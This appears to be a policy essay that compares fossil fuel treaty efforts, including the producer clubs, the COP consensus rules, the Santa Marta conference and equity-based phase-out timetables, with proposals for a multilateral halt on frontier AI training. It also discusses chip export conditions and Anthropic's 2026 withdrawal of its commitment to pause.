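| United Kingdom | Jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's London headquarters | Research jobs and American investment |
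| France | Jurisdiction over Mistral, a leading European developer | Mistral's chance of catching up |

If the club copied BOGA's core tier directly, members would have to ban large training runs on their own territory, which would be too easy for most of them. The Netherlands could ban such runs without affecting ASML, and Google could plan a run in London and carry it out in an American data center. A French limit set near the size of today's largest runs would probably not stop anything Mistral can afford. Denmark similarly gave up little when it cancelled a licensing round that few companies wanted.

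The entry condition should therefore cover the inputs as well. Before joining, a government would ban companies by law from carrying out or directing training above an agreed limit, including from offices in its territory. It would also allow exports of essential machines, materials and memory only to buyers that agreed to report where the resulting AI chips went and to supply them only to data centers that let inspectors check for prohibited training. Manufacturers could continue making chips for phones and cars. Joining would be costly because members would lose sales to any buyer that refused these terms.

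In return, members would share a network of data centers reserved for running permitted models. If a foreign government or company cut off a member's access, its hospitals, schools and businesses could switch to the network, using openly available models where necessary. Non-members could not use it. A lower risk of catastrophe would not give countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out would benefit from it too.

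States that have no frontier developer and supply no essential input could use the network if they passed the training ban and paid a share of the costs. But they should not be able to outvote the countries giving up sales, or the club would soon fill with governments that had little to lose. Any associate tier would need a firm deadline, like the one Oil Change International wanted from BOGA.

New Zealand's exit suggests that a member that repeals its law should also lose access to the shared data centers after a notice period. Before joining, governments should be encouraged to win the support of opposition parties, as Denmark did. Even then, access to the data centers might not be enough to persuade a government that thinks it can win an AI race.

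American retaliation is a more immediate problem. US export rules already cover ASML's most advanced machines, which use light sources built in San Diego, and the club's data centers would probably need American-designed chips. Members could trade memory and chipmaking machines for those chips, but they would be bargaining with a country that also helps defend them. A promise to share the losses if the United States or China punished a member would help, but South Korea, which hosts American troops, might reasonably doubt that France could replace American support.

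Britain and France could therefore start the club more easily than the Netherlands or South Korea. But without the countries that supply chipmaking machines and memory, the club would have little more power over frontier AI than BOGA has over oil.

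## Telling costless endorsements from real restraint

The fossil fuel treaty bloc is open to the same complaint as BOGA, that most of its members have little or no production to limit. Tuvalu can support an end to new oil fields without cancelling any wells. Joining also carries no obligations yet, so an oil exporter could fairly question the value of thirty such endorsements.

### How much the members produce

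Press reports and the initiative's announcements identify 24 of the 30 members. Only three of the 24 produce much coal, oil or gas. The table gives rough estimates of their recent annual output and converts them into exajoules, a unit of energy. The world produces about 520 exajoules of fossil fuels a year.

| Member | Oil (barrels a day) | Gas (billion cubic meters) | Coal (million tonnes) | Exajoules | Share of world output |
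|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 750,000 | 10 | 55 | 3.5 | 0.7% |
| Pakistan | 65,000 | 29 | 17 | 1.4 | 0.3% |
| Ghana | 110,000 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1% |
| The other 21 | Very little | Very little | Very little | Under 0.1 | Close to 0% |
| Total with Colombia | | | | 5.3 | 1.0% |
| Total without Colombia | | | | 1.8 | 0.3% |

Colombia accounts for about two thirds of the bloc's output. Before it joined in December 2023, the only sizable producer was Timor-Leste, whose one large field was nearly exhausted. The six unidentified members could raise the total, but the press would probably have covered a major producer joining.

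The producers have also kept seeking more oil and gas. In October 2025, ten months after joining, Pakistan received bids for 23 exploration blocks in its first offshore licensing round for nearly two decades. Timor-Leste's last producing field closed in June 2025, but the government still wants to develop a bigger gas deposit, Greater Sunrise, and pipe the gas to its own coast. Before joining, Ghana signed an agreement to extend the licences of its main offshore fields to 2040 in return for more drilling. Kenya has been preparing to open its first commercial oil field. Guatemala let the contract for its largest oil field, inside a national park, expire in 2025, but the field produced only a few thousand barrels a day, and Guatemala had not yet joined the bloc.

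These governments may be sincere. The proposed treaty would give poorer producers more time and money to stop, and nobody has offered Timor-Leste a replacement for its petroleum income. But so far an outsider can learn almost nothing from their membership about whether they will leave any fuel in the ground.

### What makes a promise informative

Suppose a government gets some credit, s, for endorsing a limit. Endorsing costs c₁ if the government intends to restrain production anyway, and c₂ if it does not. An observer can tell the two kinds of government apart only when

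c₁ < s < c₂

because then the sincere government endorses and the insincere one stays away. For a country with no oil, both costs are close to zero, so it would endorse either way. For Pakistan, the costs would have differed if joining had required it to cancel its offshore round. A government that wanted the gas would have refused, and one that had already decided against drilling would have lost nothing by agreeing.

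A government may promise only what it was going to do anyway, so even a demanding condition doesn't prove that it gave anything up. To measure restraint, an observer has to estimate what the government would have done without the promise.

### Who joined the coal alliance

Researchers have made that estimate for the Powering Past Coal Alliance, founded in 2017, whose members pledge to phase out coal power stations that do not capture their carbon. The alliance restricts burning coal rather than mining it, but it raises the same doubt about who joins. *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019) compares the pledges with the dates when each member's power stations would have closed anyway, estimated from how long similar ones had lasted.

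The alliance then had 30 national members and 22 states, provinces and other subnational ones, which together had 4.4% of the world's coal power capacity. Their pledges would close just under half of that capacity early, or about 2% of the world total. That would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, whereas the world's existing coal power stations were on course to emit about 150 times as much. The saving ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 billion tonnes for assumed power station lifetimes of 30 to 50 years, and it would halve if gas replaced the coal.

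Jewell and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare members with other countries, among 69 countries that got at least 1% of their electricity from coal. Members were richer, relied less on coal and mined less of it, and their governments scored higher on an index of transparency and independence. The simplest model that fitted the data well used only coal's share of electricity and the government index. Jewell and colleagues concluded that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more than the benefits of membership. The Netherlands was the clearest exception, since it promised to close three power stations that had opened only in 2015.

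The alliance has gained importance slowly. Bi, Bauer and Jewell (2021), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Policy Feasibility, Feedbacks and the Ambitions of COALitions*, put its share of world coal demand at 5%. In the 2023 journal version, they estimated a less than 5% chance that every country would join under current policies. They also warned that other industries in member countries might burn some of the coal that power stations gave up.

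### Colombia stops, then starts again

Colombia is the bloc's best example of costly restraint. Gustavo Petro became president in August 2022 and stopped awarding new oil and gas exploration contracts. In December 2023 he endorsed the treaty. *Colombia after Petro* (Könneke, 2026) calls this reliance on supply-side measures unique among fossil fuel exporters in the Global South. Coal and oil provided about 35% of Colombia's exports and 10% of government revenue in 2023, so the country had a lot to lose.

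Most of that loss would come later, because companies could continue exploring and drilling under several hundred existing contracts. Colombia produced slightly more oil in 2024 than in 2022. Petro's supporters also had an economic argument for stopping. Könneke cites an estimate that failing to prepare for falling demand could cost Colombia more than $88 billion in economic output by 2050, about 27% of its 2019 GDP.

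Opponents of the halt pointed to Colombia's gas shortages. The country's fields were declining, and in late 2024 it began importing gas for homes and industry as well as for power stations. Fabio Arjona, the environment minister in the government that followed Petro's, argued in November 2026 that restrictions on gas development had contributed to shortages and pushed some industries towards dirtier fuels, according to AsiaOne's *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The halt itself is unlikely to have been the main cause of the shortages, because a contract signed in 2022 would hardly have produced gas by then. Sirius, a large offshore discovery under an existing contract, is not expected to produce until around 2030. But Petro's hostility to the industry and his higher taxes on it may have discouraged drilling that companies were still allowed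 to do, and a longer halt would eventually have reduced supply.

The policy was also easy to reverse. Petro's government stopped offering contracts but never got a ban into law, so a successor could start offering them again without asking Congress. Könneke adds that ministries changed staff often, that the official roadmap for the energy transition lacked consistent funding, and that Petro's personal style tied the policy to him. Colombia's opposition had no stake in keeping the policy, whereas Denmark's had a reason to defend the end date because of the cross-party agreement.

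In June 2026 Petro's ally lost the presidential election to Abelardo de la Espriella, who wanted more oil and "fracking to the max" (Otchere, 2026, *What change of power in Colombia could mean for world’s fossil-fuel transition*). De la Espriella took office in August promising to revive exploration. In November Ireland, which was preparing to help lead the Santa Marta coalition, confirmed that Colombia had withdrawn. Colombia had hosted the coalition's first conference seven months earlier. Irene Vélez, Petro's former environment minister, said that the process "has a life of its own," according to AsiaOne. The meetings may continue, but the bloc has no comparable producer to replace Colombia.

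As in New Zealand, a new government reversed a halt that had been real while it lasted. An observer should therefore ask both what a promise requires its maker to give up and how many people would have to agree to reverse it.

### What non-producers can contribute

The initiative replies that countries without oil can still begin a treaty. They can put the subject on the agenda, vote for negotiations and write a text that producers join later. Small island states have done something like this before. From about 2008 they pressed for a limit of 1.5°C when most governments preferred 2°C, and in 2015 the lower figure entered the Paris Agreement. Nearly every later argument about fossil fuels has used that figure, including the Production Gap Report's. But emissions kept rising, so the islands changed governments' stated goals much more than their actions.

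They have since found allies among producers. At the November 2026 climate talks, 23 countries asked for the transition away from fossil fuels to return to the draft decision, according to Carbon Brief's *23 countries call for COP31 cover text to include ‘transition away’* (2026). They included Tuvalu, Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands, along with producers such as Brazil, Indonesia and the United Kingdom. The final text did not mention fossil fuels. The Fossil Fuel Treaty Initiative's *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance* accuses wealthy countries of using the phrase "transition away" as a "smokescreen" and of repackaging existing policies as new plans. The accusation seems fair, but several members of the initiative's own bloc have offered no new policies either.

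The coal alliance offers some support for the idea that bigger players join later. Germany joined in 2019, when it had about as much coal power as all the earlier members combined, and South Korea joined in 2025. South Korea is the more interesting case because the 2019 study had not listed it among the large coal users most likely to join. But Germany had drawn up its plan to quit coal before it joined, so joining may not have changed its policy.

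Peter Newell, one of the treaty proposal's originators, expects exporters to become easier to persuade as their customers buy less fuel, according to Changemakr Asia. That fits the coal study's finding that countries join when leaving coal is cheap. But if exporters that joined then produced less, the main reason might be falling demand rather than the treaty. Newell also worries that large producers would press for a weaker text, so a treaty could gain members but do less to limit fossil fuels.

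The reply would be much more convincing if a producer cancelled a planned licensing round and stuck to that decision when prices rose. Interviews or cabinet papers showing that the treaty had influenced the decision would help. Members without oil could also give something up, for example by refusing to import fuel from new fields.

### Ranking promises about AI

A campaign for an AI halt will face the same doubts if none of its first supporters hosts a frontier developer. The table ranks possible commitments roughly by how much supporters would have to give up, from least to most.

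| Commitment | Main cost | What it would take to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| A statement by a state with no frontier developer | Almost nothing | Another statement |
| A ban on large training runs in that state | A remote chance of hosting a developer | Repeal of the law |
| Refusal of data centers that reject inspections | Investment and tax revenue | A new permit |
| A British or French ban on large runs, including those directed from offices there | Research jobs and the chance to catch up | Repeal of the law |
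| Dutch or South Korean conditions on exports of machines or memory | Sales, and possible American or Chinese retaliation | A new export rule |
| A pause by one frontier company | Customers, staff and perhaps its place at the frontier | A decision by its managers |
| A halt by the United States or China alone | What its government sees as a military and economic advantage | A new law or executive order |

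The order depends on the country and on where the limit is set. The United Arab Emirates, which is building a huge data center campus with American companies, would give up far more by refusing uninspected data centers than Costa Rica would. A ban on training runs ten times larger than anyone plans would require no sacrifice, even from the United States. As in the coal study, analysts could estimate which training runs a country's companies would have carried out without the promise, and count only the ones that did not happen.

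Commitments that require little sacrifice are still worth collecting. A statement by Costa Rica could help start negotiations, and a domestic ban would at least make its parliament debate the question. But campaigners should not present the number of such statements as a measure of how much AI development has stopped.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied safety measures to its models' abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, would require stricter safeguards, and the company would pause development and release if it could not put them in place in time. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund.

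On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not use those tests to show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had appeared. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And some safeguards needed for future models, such as protection from theft by the most capable foreign intelligence agencies, might be impossible for one company to achieve.

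The main argument, made in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months.

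The old promise was weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out, it contained an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. On balance they preferred an honest change to a promise the company would not keep, but they regretted the loss of a signal to governments. Stopping work at great expense would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, whereas a report of high risk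 would attract much less attention.

Anthropic's pledge required little sacrifice in 2023, when the dangerous capability levels seemed far away, and the company withdrew it as they came closer. A country with no known oil could likewise promise never to drill, then change its mind after finding some. Anthropic has been willing to make substantial sacrifices over how customers use its models, as its dispute with the Pentagon showed. Its reasoning about rivals may also be right. But every developer, and every country that hosts one, could use the same reasoning to justify not stopping first.

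A conditional promise is one way around this. The new policy includes some commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. Governments could sign a halt that took effect only once the United States and China had both ratified it. Neither country would give up much by signing until the other joined, so a signature alone would be weak evidence of restraint. It would be stronger evidence if the signatory also let inspectors into its data centers straight away, since a government that planned to cheat would have a reason to refuse. The condition would also let either country block the treaty. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years later it has still not entered into force because some of them have not ratified it.

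## Choosing where to negotiate: UN climate talks and the Santa Marta conference

Governments that want to halt frontier AI need somewhere to negotiate, and the forum's rules determine who can block them. Fossil fuel campaigners have learned this at the COPs, the annual conferences of the UN climate convention. The latest, COP31 in Antalya, closed on 22 November 2026 without agreeing on a statement about fossil fuels that many countries had demanded. Seven months earlier, 57 countries had met in Santa Marta, Colombia, partly to avoid the COP's rules.

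### How a few producers can block a text

The COP has never adopted a rule on voting. Its draft rule 42 would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. The same provision applied while governments negotiated the convention, but they never used it, according to Carbon Brief's *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*. Before the first COP in 1995, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other members of the oil exporters' group OPEC argued against any last-resort vote. American industry lobbyists supported them, according to a Climate Home News opinion article, *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*. The first conference decided to apply all the draft rules except rule 42, according to a UNFCCC document. Most other UN bodies can vote in at least some circumstances, according to Grist.

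Decisions at the UN climate talks need consensus, which means that no government formally objects when the conference president proposes to adopt a text. Presidents have occasionally overruled a lone objector, as Mexico's foreign minister did with Bolivia in 2010, but it is hard to imagine one overruling Saudi Arabia or the European Union.

With about 200 parties, even rare objections become likely. If each party independently had a 1% chance of objecting to a sentence, the chance that nobody objected would be

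0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

This is only an illustration. Real governments coordinate with their allies and make most of their objections in private, and the president usually removes the disputed sentence before the final session.

The rule favors producers because companies go on drilling as before when governments can't agree on a text about fossil fuels.

Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed in 2011 to amend the UN climate convention to allow voting. Three quarters of the parties could adopt the amendment, but it would bind only the countries that ratified it. *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026) reports that COP31 put the proposal on hold on its opening day.

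### From coal in Glasgow to a lost road map in Belém

Since 2021, the main statements on fossil fuels have appeared in cover decisions, broad political texts that the host country proposes alongside the technical negotiations. Pardikar (2026) explains in *Counterpoint* that these texts carry less legal weight than decisions on the formal agenda and have no monitoring.

At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the draft agreement called for a phase-out of coal power. India objected in the final session, and governments settled for a "phase-down" of unabated coal power, meaning plants that do not capture their carbon. The final text set no deadline and covered oil and gas only through a line on inefficient fossil fuel subsidies. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments went further, calling on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems." But in the same text they accepted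 gas as a transition fuel and promoted carbon capture.

Countries at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, discussed how to make the transition. Perry World House's *Reflections from COP30* says that 29 countries signed a letter asking for a road map and that press reports put the number of supporters above 80. One draft contained three options for including a road map, but later drafts had none. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *COP30 decisions*, negotiators told each other that a road map was a red line for Saudi Arabia and Russia, among others. In the closing session, the conference's Brazilian president, André Corrêa do Lago, announced that he would support work on a road map under his own responsibility (C2ES). Countries could not block this work, but it did not commit them to anything.

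### What happened in Antalya

The dispute at COP31 was about whether to mention fossil fuels at all. In early consultations, some governments asked for a text that would "not target specific sectors or energy sources", according to the COP31 Presidency's *Summary of Reflections Expressed by Parties During Consultations* (2026). Saudi Arabia held to that position throughout and also wanted the text to promote carbon capture, according to delegates interviewed for *Saudi Arabia’s influence loomed large over failed COP31 deal* (Volcovici and McFarlane, 2026).

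The final draft gave Saudi Arabia most of what it wanted. According to *The COP We Need #7* (Goodfellow, 2026), it recalled the Dubai agreement as a whole without naming fossil fuels, and it set an aspiration to capture carbon at "gigatonne scale" by 2035. A gigatonne a year would be roughly twenty times what carbon capture plants can handle today. At least 32 countries rejected the draft, including the EU, the UK and some of the countries most vulnerable to climate change (Carbon Brief, *Media reaction*, 2026).

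The conference failed only in part. Carbon Brief's analysis of 23 November reports fairly limited or procedural decisions on a "just transition" mechanism and on help for countries struck by climate disasters. Catherine Abreu of the International Climate Politics Hub pointed out in Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026) that most earlier COPs had ended without a cover decision. The losses included the work programme on cutting emissions, which governments postponed to 2027.

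Participants disagree about who was to blame. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, said oil states had "hijacked" the conference. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out while resisting more money for poorer countries. OPEC's secretary general called the EU hypocritical because its imports of liquefied gas had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025 (李, 2026, *欧佩克秘书长指责欧盟阻碍气候谈判*).

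Sources also disagree about how many countries wanted fossil fuels in the text. Volcovici and McFarlane report that about 130 countries backed a letter demanding this. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposed to the EU's demand had more than 100 members. There are fewer than 200 parties, so if both figures are right, some countries must be counted in both. That could happen because a country can sign a letter that its negotiating group does not support.

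A two-thirds vote might not have saved the fossil fuel language. If all 197 states had voted, it would have needed 132 votes, slightly more than the higher estimate of its support. Voting would have weakened Saudi Arabia's veto, but supporters would still have had to win over poorer countries that wanted money first.

The fossil fuel treaty bloc did not act together either. Pardikar notes that Vanuatu, the Marshall Islands and Panama objected to the draft, whereas Nepal said it would not be good to go home without a cover decision. Ghana, speaking for the African countries, was willing to accept the draft. All five belong to the bloc, so a government's support for a treaty doesn't reliably show how it will respond to a weaker deal.

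### The Santa Marta conference

From 24 to 29 April 2026, Colombia and the Netherlands hosted the first conference on transitioning away from fossil fuels. The 57 participating countries account for about a third of the world's economic output. They included large fossil fuel consumers such as Germany and Italy, and substantial producers such as Canada, Brazil, Australia and Nigeria. Colombia's environment minister at the time, Irene Vélez, said the hosts had not invited the United States, China or Russia because they wanted to avoid repeating the arguments of COP30.

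About 400 academics met first and planned a scientific panel that would quickly analyze the options of any country wanting to speed up its transition. Ministers then agreed on three workstreams:

- **Road maps.** Countries would write national and regional plans and connect them to their UN climate pledges.
- **Finance.** They would look for ways to reduce fossil fuel subsidies and the debts that push poorer countries to keep drilling. Some of those countries pay several times as much as rich ones to borrow for renewable energy.
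- **Trade.** They would work towards a trading system that depends less on fossil fuels.

Eighteen countries supported a binding agreement on fossil fuels, but the conference ended without one, and without the agreement to start negotiations that the treaty initiative had hoped for. Removing the main opponents made the conversation easier, but many of the remaining countries were not ready to accept a legal limit on their own production.

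The road maps are the most concrete result so far. By COP31, growing coalitions of countries were promoting Brazil's global road map and national versions of it, according to Carbon Brief. The treaty initiative complains that wealthy countries have used such plans to repackage existing policies. A road map would be more convincing if it gave a date for the last new licence and named the projects the government would cancel. The road maps are voluntary, but several developing countries in Antalya threatened to withhold consensus if the cover decision included any voluntary initiative, Chatterjee and Kung report.

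Tuvalu and Ireland plan to host the second conference in the Pacific in July 2027. Colombia announced after its change of government that it would withdraw from the coalition. The new hosts produce very little oil or gas, so countries at the next meeting may find it easier to agree on a treaty mandate but harder to show that a treaty would reduce production.

### Three routes to an agreement

| Route | Who can block it | Results on fossil fuels | AI equivalent |
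|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus inside the UN | Almost any determined government | "Transitioning away" in 2023, no cover decision in 2026 | A UN text that needs every government's consent |
| A conference of the willing | Only those who attend | Road maps and workstreams, nothing binding | A conference of middle powers |
| Talks among the main producers | Each large producer | Temporary cuts to support prices | Talks between the United States and China |

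Oil producers have shown that they can limit supply when it suits them. In April 2020, after the pandemic had sharply reduced demand, OPEC and its partners agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day, about a tenth of the world's supply. They reached the deal in days, and most of them kept to it fairly well at first. But they made the cut to raise prices, and they planned to restore production later.

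Large powers can also make a UN agreement easier to reach. In past years the United States and China settled some of their differences before a COP, for example in a joint statement shortly before the Dubai talks. Several negotiators told Volcovici and McFarlane that the lack of such coordination in 2026 had strengthened Saudi Arabia's position.

The 1963 partial nuclear test ban is a better precedent for AI. After years of slow talks in larger groups, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. More than 100 other countries signed within months, but France and China did not and kept testing in the atmosphere. The small group could finish quickly only by leaving out the hardest issue, underground tests, which the three powers dropped partly because they could not agree on inspections.

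### Where governments discuss AI

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, along with a scientific panel of 40 experts. It scheduled the Dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments, companies and researchers use the Dialogue to exchange views, and its chairs write a summary. The Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate a limit on training, and military AI is outside its scope.

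Diplomats negotiating limits on AI do not have to copy the COP's consensus rule, since the UN General Assembly can decide by vote. In February 2026 it approved the members of the AI scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly could appoint experts over US opposition, but it could not bind the United States to a treaty the country had not joined.

Governments have also held a series of AI summits outside the UN:

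| Summit | Outcome | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they would set | Companies from both took part |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries signed a general declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed; the United States refused, as did Britain |
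| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organizations endorsed a voluntary declaration | Both endorsed it |

Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit in 2027. The summits' official titles have moved from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the number of supporters has grown as the texts' demands on frontier developers have weakened. The COPs had a similar problem, although a government that refuses to sign a summit text cannot stop the others from signing. The Seoul promise came closest to a supply-side limit, but it was voluntary. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its commitment to pause suggests that such promises may do little to restrain a company that fears its rivals.

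Direct talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI countries, have produced less in writing. Their officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement restricts a use of AI that neither military was likely to want, and neither government has accepted a limit on AI training.

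### The cost of leaving out the United States and China

The Santa Marta countries could reduce warming slightly even without the largest producers. If Canada and Brazil cancelled new oil fields, other producers would probably replace part of the lost oil, but not all of it.

A group of countries that halted AI training without the United States and China would achieve much less. In early 2025 those two countries had about 90% of the known capacity in large AI computing clusters, so all the others together had about a tenth. Suppose, generously, that a halt everywhere else somehow reduced the compute available to the frontier by that tenth. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers would make up the loss in

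ln(1 / 0.9) / ln(5) ≈ 0.065 years

or about 24 days. In reality American and Chinese developers might lose nothing, and some researchers from the halted projects would go to work for them.

Santa Marta's hosts could leave out the main opponents and still discuss reductions that would matter, but an AI conference that did the same would exclude nearly all the activity it wanted to limit. A single uncontrollable model could also undo the benefits of everyone else's restraint.

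### What a conference without them could do

Such a conference could still prepare an agreement and make it more attractive. Its members could write a draft treaty, test inspection methods at their own data centers, and settle technical questions such as how to count training compute. The United States and China would then have a text to start from if an accident or a change of leadership made them want a halt quickly. A scientific panel like the one planned at Santa Marta could advise smaller governments that have no AI institute.

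All three Santa Marta workstreams could be usefully adapted to AI. In national road maps, governments could set out which training runs they would refuse and how they would keep hospitals and businesses supplied with existing models. In the finance workstream, they could review the tax breaks and cheap electricity they offer data centers, and limit them to sites that accept inspections. The trade workstream would have the most power over countries outside the conference, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could use it to agree on conditions for their chip-related exports. The Dutch government already has experience from co-hosting Santa Marta.

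Members could also agree to ban the sale of any model trained above a set limit after a set date. Existing models would remain available, but frontier developers would lose customers for new ones. If the EU, Japan, India and Brazil all joined, the lost sales could make the next large training run harder to finance. But members' own companies would have to compete with American and Chinese firms that had better models, and they would press for exceptions from the start. The ban would also do little to stop a developer that used its new model only internally or sold it to its own government.

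An AI conference should have a different guest list from Santa Marta's. China might well attend, since it signed the Bletchley and Paris declarations and in 2025 proposed a world AI cooperation organization based in Shanghai. If China came and the United States did not, American officials could dismiss the conference as a Chinese project, and the Netherlands and South Korea would find it harder to take part. The hosts could reduce that risk by inviting China and the United States on the same terms and, like the governments that wrote the landmine treaty, adopting a two-thirds voting rule before the first session. Either country could then argue for a weaker text but could not stop the others from finishing one.

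## Deciding who stops first

Each producer will ask why it should stop before its rivals. The 1992 UN climate convention offers a starting point in its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities." Under this principle, every country must help protect the climate, but countries that did more to cause the problem, or that have more money and technology, must do more and act sooner. Diplomats wrote the principle for emissions, and it is harder to apply to oil fields.

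### Ranking the producers

On efficiency grounds, the cheapest fields should stay open longest. climatechange.ie's *Majority of Fossil Fuels Must Stay in Ground to Meet 1.5C Goal* describes an energy model that allocates remaining production by cost and carbon intensity. Cheap fuel also helps poor households, which spend the largest share of their income on energy. But Muttitt and Kartha (2020) object in *Equity, Climate Justice and Fossil Fuel Extraction* that the price of a barrel leaves out the cost of retraining workers or rebuilding a town's economy.

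Letting the poorest countries stop producing last has drawbacks, even though it sounds fairer. Their fuel is often expensive to extract. Most of Tanzania's gas would be worth extracting only if oil sold for more than $125 a barrel. The money may not reach poor people, and projects commonly run for 30 or 40 years, much longer than the carbon budget allows.

Using historical responsibility to decide who stops first gives odd results. Chad had been extracting oil for about fifteen years when Muttitt and Kartha wrote, while Mozambique was just starting, so Chad bore more responsibility. But a quarter of Chad's public budget came from oil, so stopping would hurt it more. Foreign companies also took much of the profit from extraction in poor countries.

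Muttitt and Kartha put more weight on how much a country depends on fossil fuel extraction and how well it can cope with ending it. Canada and Oman have similar incomes per person, but oil provided a negligible share of Canada's public revenue and more than 70% of Oman's. Coal mining employed 0.03% of German workers and 0.6% of Chinese workers. If both countries could move the same share of their workforce from coal mining into new jobs each year, China would need twenty times as long to move all its miners.

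Muttitt and Kartha conclude that extraction should fall fastest where the fewest jobs and public services depend on it and where the country can best afford the change. A cheap Norwegian field might therefore close before an expensive Nigerian one. Rich countries should help poor ones pay for the change. But where extraction violates people's rights, governments should reform or stop it immediately, no matter how poor the country is.

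### From a carbon budget to end dates

Calverley and Anderson (2022), in *Phaseout Pathways for Fossil Fuel Production Within Paris-compliant Carbon Budgets*, turned similar principles into a timetable for the 88 countries that produce nearly all the world's oil and gas. Their central case starts with a budget of 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2020, which gives an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Emissions in 2020 and 2021 used 78.5 billion, and Calverley and Anderson set aside 60 billion for making cement, which leaves about 361 billion. The fastest coal phase-out they thought feasible, ending in 2030 in developed countries and 2040 in developing ones, would use 145 billion of that, leaving about 215 billion for oil and gas.

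That is 9.9 years of oil and gas at 2018 output. If every country kept its share of production, each would have 9.9 years. Calverley and Anderson instead sorted the countries into five groups by income per person, leaving out income from oil and gas, to show how well each could manage without it. The two richest groups would then give about a fifth of their combined budget, 29 billion tonnes, to the other three. The richest group would provide 83% of this transfer, and the poorest would receive 53%.

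| Group | Average income per person without oil and gas | Share of world oil and gas | Years of 2018 output allowed | Cut by 2030 | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (includes the US, Norway, Qatar) | $50,495 | 35% | 6.6 | 74% | 2034 |
| 2 (includes Saudi Arabia, Russia) | $27,753 | 30% | 9.3 | 43% | 2039 |
| 3 | $17,086 | 11% | 11.6 | 28% | 2043 |
| 4 | $10,230 | 13% | 13.5 | 18% | 2045 |
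| 5 (includes South Sudan) | $3,605 | 11% | 15.9 | 14% | 2050 |

The end date is the first year in which output is no more than 5% of its 2018 level. All the dates depend on the carbon budget. They run from 2031 to 2042 for a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and from 2045 to 2062 for an even chance of limiting it to 1.7°C. Denmark's 2050 end date is too late for the richest group even under the loosest budget.

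An end date also does little to limit total extraction unless it comes with a schedule of cuts. A country that extracts 100 units a year for 12 years and then stops has extracted 1,200, while one that declines steadily to zero over the same period has extracted 600. The richest group's allowance began in January 2022 and would last 6.6 years at 2018 output, until around August 2028.

Calverley and Anderson chose the size of the transfer by judgment, because a smaller one required the poorest countries to stop implausibly early and a larger one did the same to the richest. Starting from current shares also favors the countries that already produce the most. They concede that this is a weak version of fairness, and argue that the remaining budget is too small for later deadlines alone to be fair to poor producers, so rich countries would also have to send them money.

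### The timetables offered since

The Civil Society Equity Review's *An Equitable Phaseout of Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2023), backed by a large coalition of campaign groups, sets a separate phaseout date for each country and fuel. It measures how much a country depends on extraction for energy, public revenue and jobs, and gives dependence more weight in poorer countries. Countries with above-average financial capacity would also have to pay, whether or not they produce fossil fuels.

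| Country | Oil ends | Coal ends | Gas ends | Share of international support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2031 | 2031 | 2031 | Pays 46.3% |
| Norway | 2030 | None listed | 2030 | Pays 0.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 2041 | None listed | 2034 | Pays 1.5% |
| China | 2031 | 2034 | 2031 | Can receive |
| India | 2031 | 2036 | 2031 | Can receive |
| Iraq | 2050 | None listed | 2033 | Can receive |

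India's dates are early because its economy depends little on extracting oil and gas, but it would need help to meet them. The Civil Society Equity Review estimates total support at a minimum of $209 billion a year, of which the United States would owe about $97 billion. Congress seems very unlikely to approve either the American end date or the payment.

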